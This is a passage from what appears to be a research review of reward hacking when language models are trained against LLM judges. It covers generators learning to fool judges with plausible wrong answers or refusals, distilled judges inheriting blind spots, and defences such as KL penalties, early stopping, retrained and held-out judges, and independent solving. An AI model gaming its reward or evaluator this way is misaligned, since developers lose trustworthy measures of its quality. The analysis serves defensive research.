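| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Unanimous panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% |

All the judges were affected, though the Llama judge changed least. These wrong answers looked like ordinary solutions but contained arithmetic mistakes, so they could fool any judge that went by how plausible a solution looked. Zhou had also used an answer format that suppressed the generator's reasoning and kept its accuracy low. When the generator could reason normally, it was right most of the time, and the gap between its approval rate and its accuracy was only 8.6 points. That gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a more accurate generator leaves less room for this kind of exploitation.

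Wang found, much as Liu and colleagues did, that tricks that worked on weak judges often failed on other judges, while those that worked on better judges carried over more widely. A likely reason is that a better judge rejects tricks that depend on one model's quirks, so training continues until it produces a trick that works on many models.

### Did distillation pass on the gold judge's weaknesses?

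Another possible explanation for Liu and colleagues' results is that the distilled judges learned the gold judge's blind spots when they imitated its reasoning. A generator that learned to exploit a distilled judge would then also have been learning, indirectly, to exploit the gold judge.

The judges trained without distillation support this idea. They reasoned before scoring and learned from the same gold scores, but the generators trained with them couldn't fool the gold judge. Using an unmodified Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring as the judge also barely improved the gold judge's scores. The generators' success seems to have depended on the judges imitating the reasoning. When the judges imitated shorter reasoning, the generators did worse under the gold judge.

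But distillation may have made the judges better at resisting easy tricks. The same strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, whose reasoning the judges were not trained to imitate. This suggests that many models share the weakness, or at least that two OpenAI models do.

One way to test whether distillation passes on a teacher's blind spots would be to distil two sets of Qwen judges, one from gpt-oss-120b and the other from a strong model by another company, and train the same Llama generator with each. Both teachers, acting as gold judges, and human readers would then score all the answers. If blind spots are passed on, each generator's answers should be overrated, relative to the human scores, more by its own judge's teacher than by the other teacher. If both teachers overrate both generators' answers equally, the weakness is probably general.

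An easier test would be to have the judges trained without distillation score the answers that Liu and colleagues already have. If those judges also gave the answers high marks, we wouldn't need inherited blind spots to explain why the strategy worked. The generators trained with those judges might just not have found the strategy.

### Penalties and early stopping

In theory, a KL penalty can hold back a rare trick. Suppose ordinary answers score 4, a trick scores 9, and the generator originally uses it once in a million answers. Under the standard guidance formula with a penalty strength of b = 0.5, the trick would make up about 2% of the output. With b = 0.25, it would make up 99.8%. Small changes in the penalty can determine whether the trick takes over, and a developer who doesn't know about the trick can't calculate a safe value. A stronger penalty also holds back real improvements.

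Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training early. The generator moved less far from its starting point, but its gold score at any given KL divergence was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with the 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason, and the Llama generator exploited the judge at every weight.

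*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for a related method, entropy regularisation, which rewards a generator for keeping its output varied. If two answers score 0.80 and 0.79, a generator that only maximises its score always writes the first. An error that adds 0.02 to the second answer's score makes it always write the second. With an entropy weight of 0.1, the same error would only reduce the first answer's share from 52.5% to 47.5%. Xu proves that this kind of regularisation makes behaviour change gradually when the reward changes, though the generator also writes worse answers more often. Regularisation limits the effect of small scoring errors, but the generator can still come to rely on a trick that earns a much higher score.

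Early stopping needs a measure of quality that the generator hasn't learned to exploit. With the judges that didn't reason, a developer watching the gold judge's scores could have stopped training before the scores fell. But the scores kept rising with the distilled judges, so the same rule would have chosen a generator that refused its users' requests.

Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure offers another way to decide when to stop, but only for tricks developers already know to look for. The winning trick had usually earned a few hundred rewards before it took hold, so the researchers could estimate when this would happen. They correctly predicted the first trick in nine of ten further runs, and each of those tricks took hold within the predicted range of steps.

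### Updating the judge during training

As the generator changes, developers can collect its new answers, label them and train a new judge. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve suggests how much this might help. If they divide the same amount of training into k stages, each with a new judge, the final gold score should rise by

β · d · log k

With β = 0.25 and d = 8, four stages would add about 2.8. The calculation assumes that every new judge has the same α and β and that the distances from each stage add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption. New judges also wouldn't remove the losses from ordinary noise in the scores.

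Updating the judge helps only if the new labels give the exploit low scores. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold judge scored the Llama generator's refusals highly, so retraining the smaller judges on those scores would probably have made them rate refusals even higher. The new labels would need to come from people, or from a judge that doesn't reward the exploit.

Removing one of the judge's weaknesses can also lead the generator to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one of the tricks. In three of the repeated runs, the generator adopted the trick with the next-highest exposure, as the researchers had predicted.

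Gupta and Joshi report more success training a judge to reject known tricks. In one study, this reduced the number of wrongly accepted answers during training from an average of 655 to 42 over ten runs and prevented all eight collapses seen without it. But a new search found other tricks that the improved judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

Occasional exact checking also helps, where it is possible. In experiments with planted errors, replacing the faulty checker with an exact one every tenth step turned a permanent stall into a delay. Preventing a complete collapse required exact checking every second step, and even then the generator kept using the trick.

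### Checking with a judge from another lineage

Developers can also use a second judge only to check the generator's progress. Because this judge supplies no rewards, using it avoids the damage that Malik and colleagues found when they trained a generator with reward models from another lineage.

Zhou's results show how much warning a second judge might give. During training, the share of wrong answers accepted rose by 26 points for the Qwen training judge but only 9 points for the Llama judge, so a developer comparing the two would have seen their verdicts diverge. A Gemma judge would have given a weaker warning, because its share rose by 15 points. Even the Llama judge accepted more wrong answers than before, so its approval couldn't prove that the generator had improved.

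A held-out judge also becomes less independent if it supplies the training judge's labels or reasoning, as gpt-oss-120b did for Liu and colleagues. A safer held-out judge would come from a different company than the training judge and have had no part in its training. No one has yet tested such a judge on the Llama generator's refusals. People spotted the problem easily, so reading a small sample of answers is still useful, whatever the judges' scores are.

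The judging procedure can matter more than the judge's model family. Zhou's Qwen judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when asked to redo the calculation while looking at the proposed solution. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. Used as a training reward, this second procedure kept the share of wrong answers accepted at zero.

A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its rate of false acceptance can't be higher than its own error rate on those problems. The method therefore depends on the judge's ability to solve them. It also needs answers that can be matched exactly, so it would be much harder to apply to the open-ended requests in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

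### Making answers easier to check

Another proposal is to train the generator to write answers that a weaker judge can check. Rewarding it only for the judge's approval doesn't achieve this, as the experiments with small judges show. The reward would have to go only to answers that are both correct and acceptable to the judge, so that a convincing wrong answer gets no reward.

This is possible on problems with known answers. When Wang rewarded the 1.5-billion-parameter generator only for correct answers, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, whereas judges' rewards had produced no clear gain. Wang didn't test whether the correct answers also became easier to check. None of Wang, Zhou, or Liu and colleagues trained a generator with both requirements.

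A useful experiment would train a generator this way on problems with known answers, then test it on different kinds of problems. It would measure whether the weaker judge accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones. If the benefit appeared only on the kinds used in training, it wouldn't extend to questions without known answers, where developers most need a judge.
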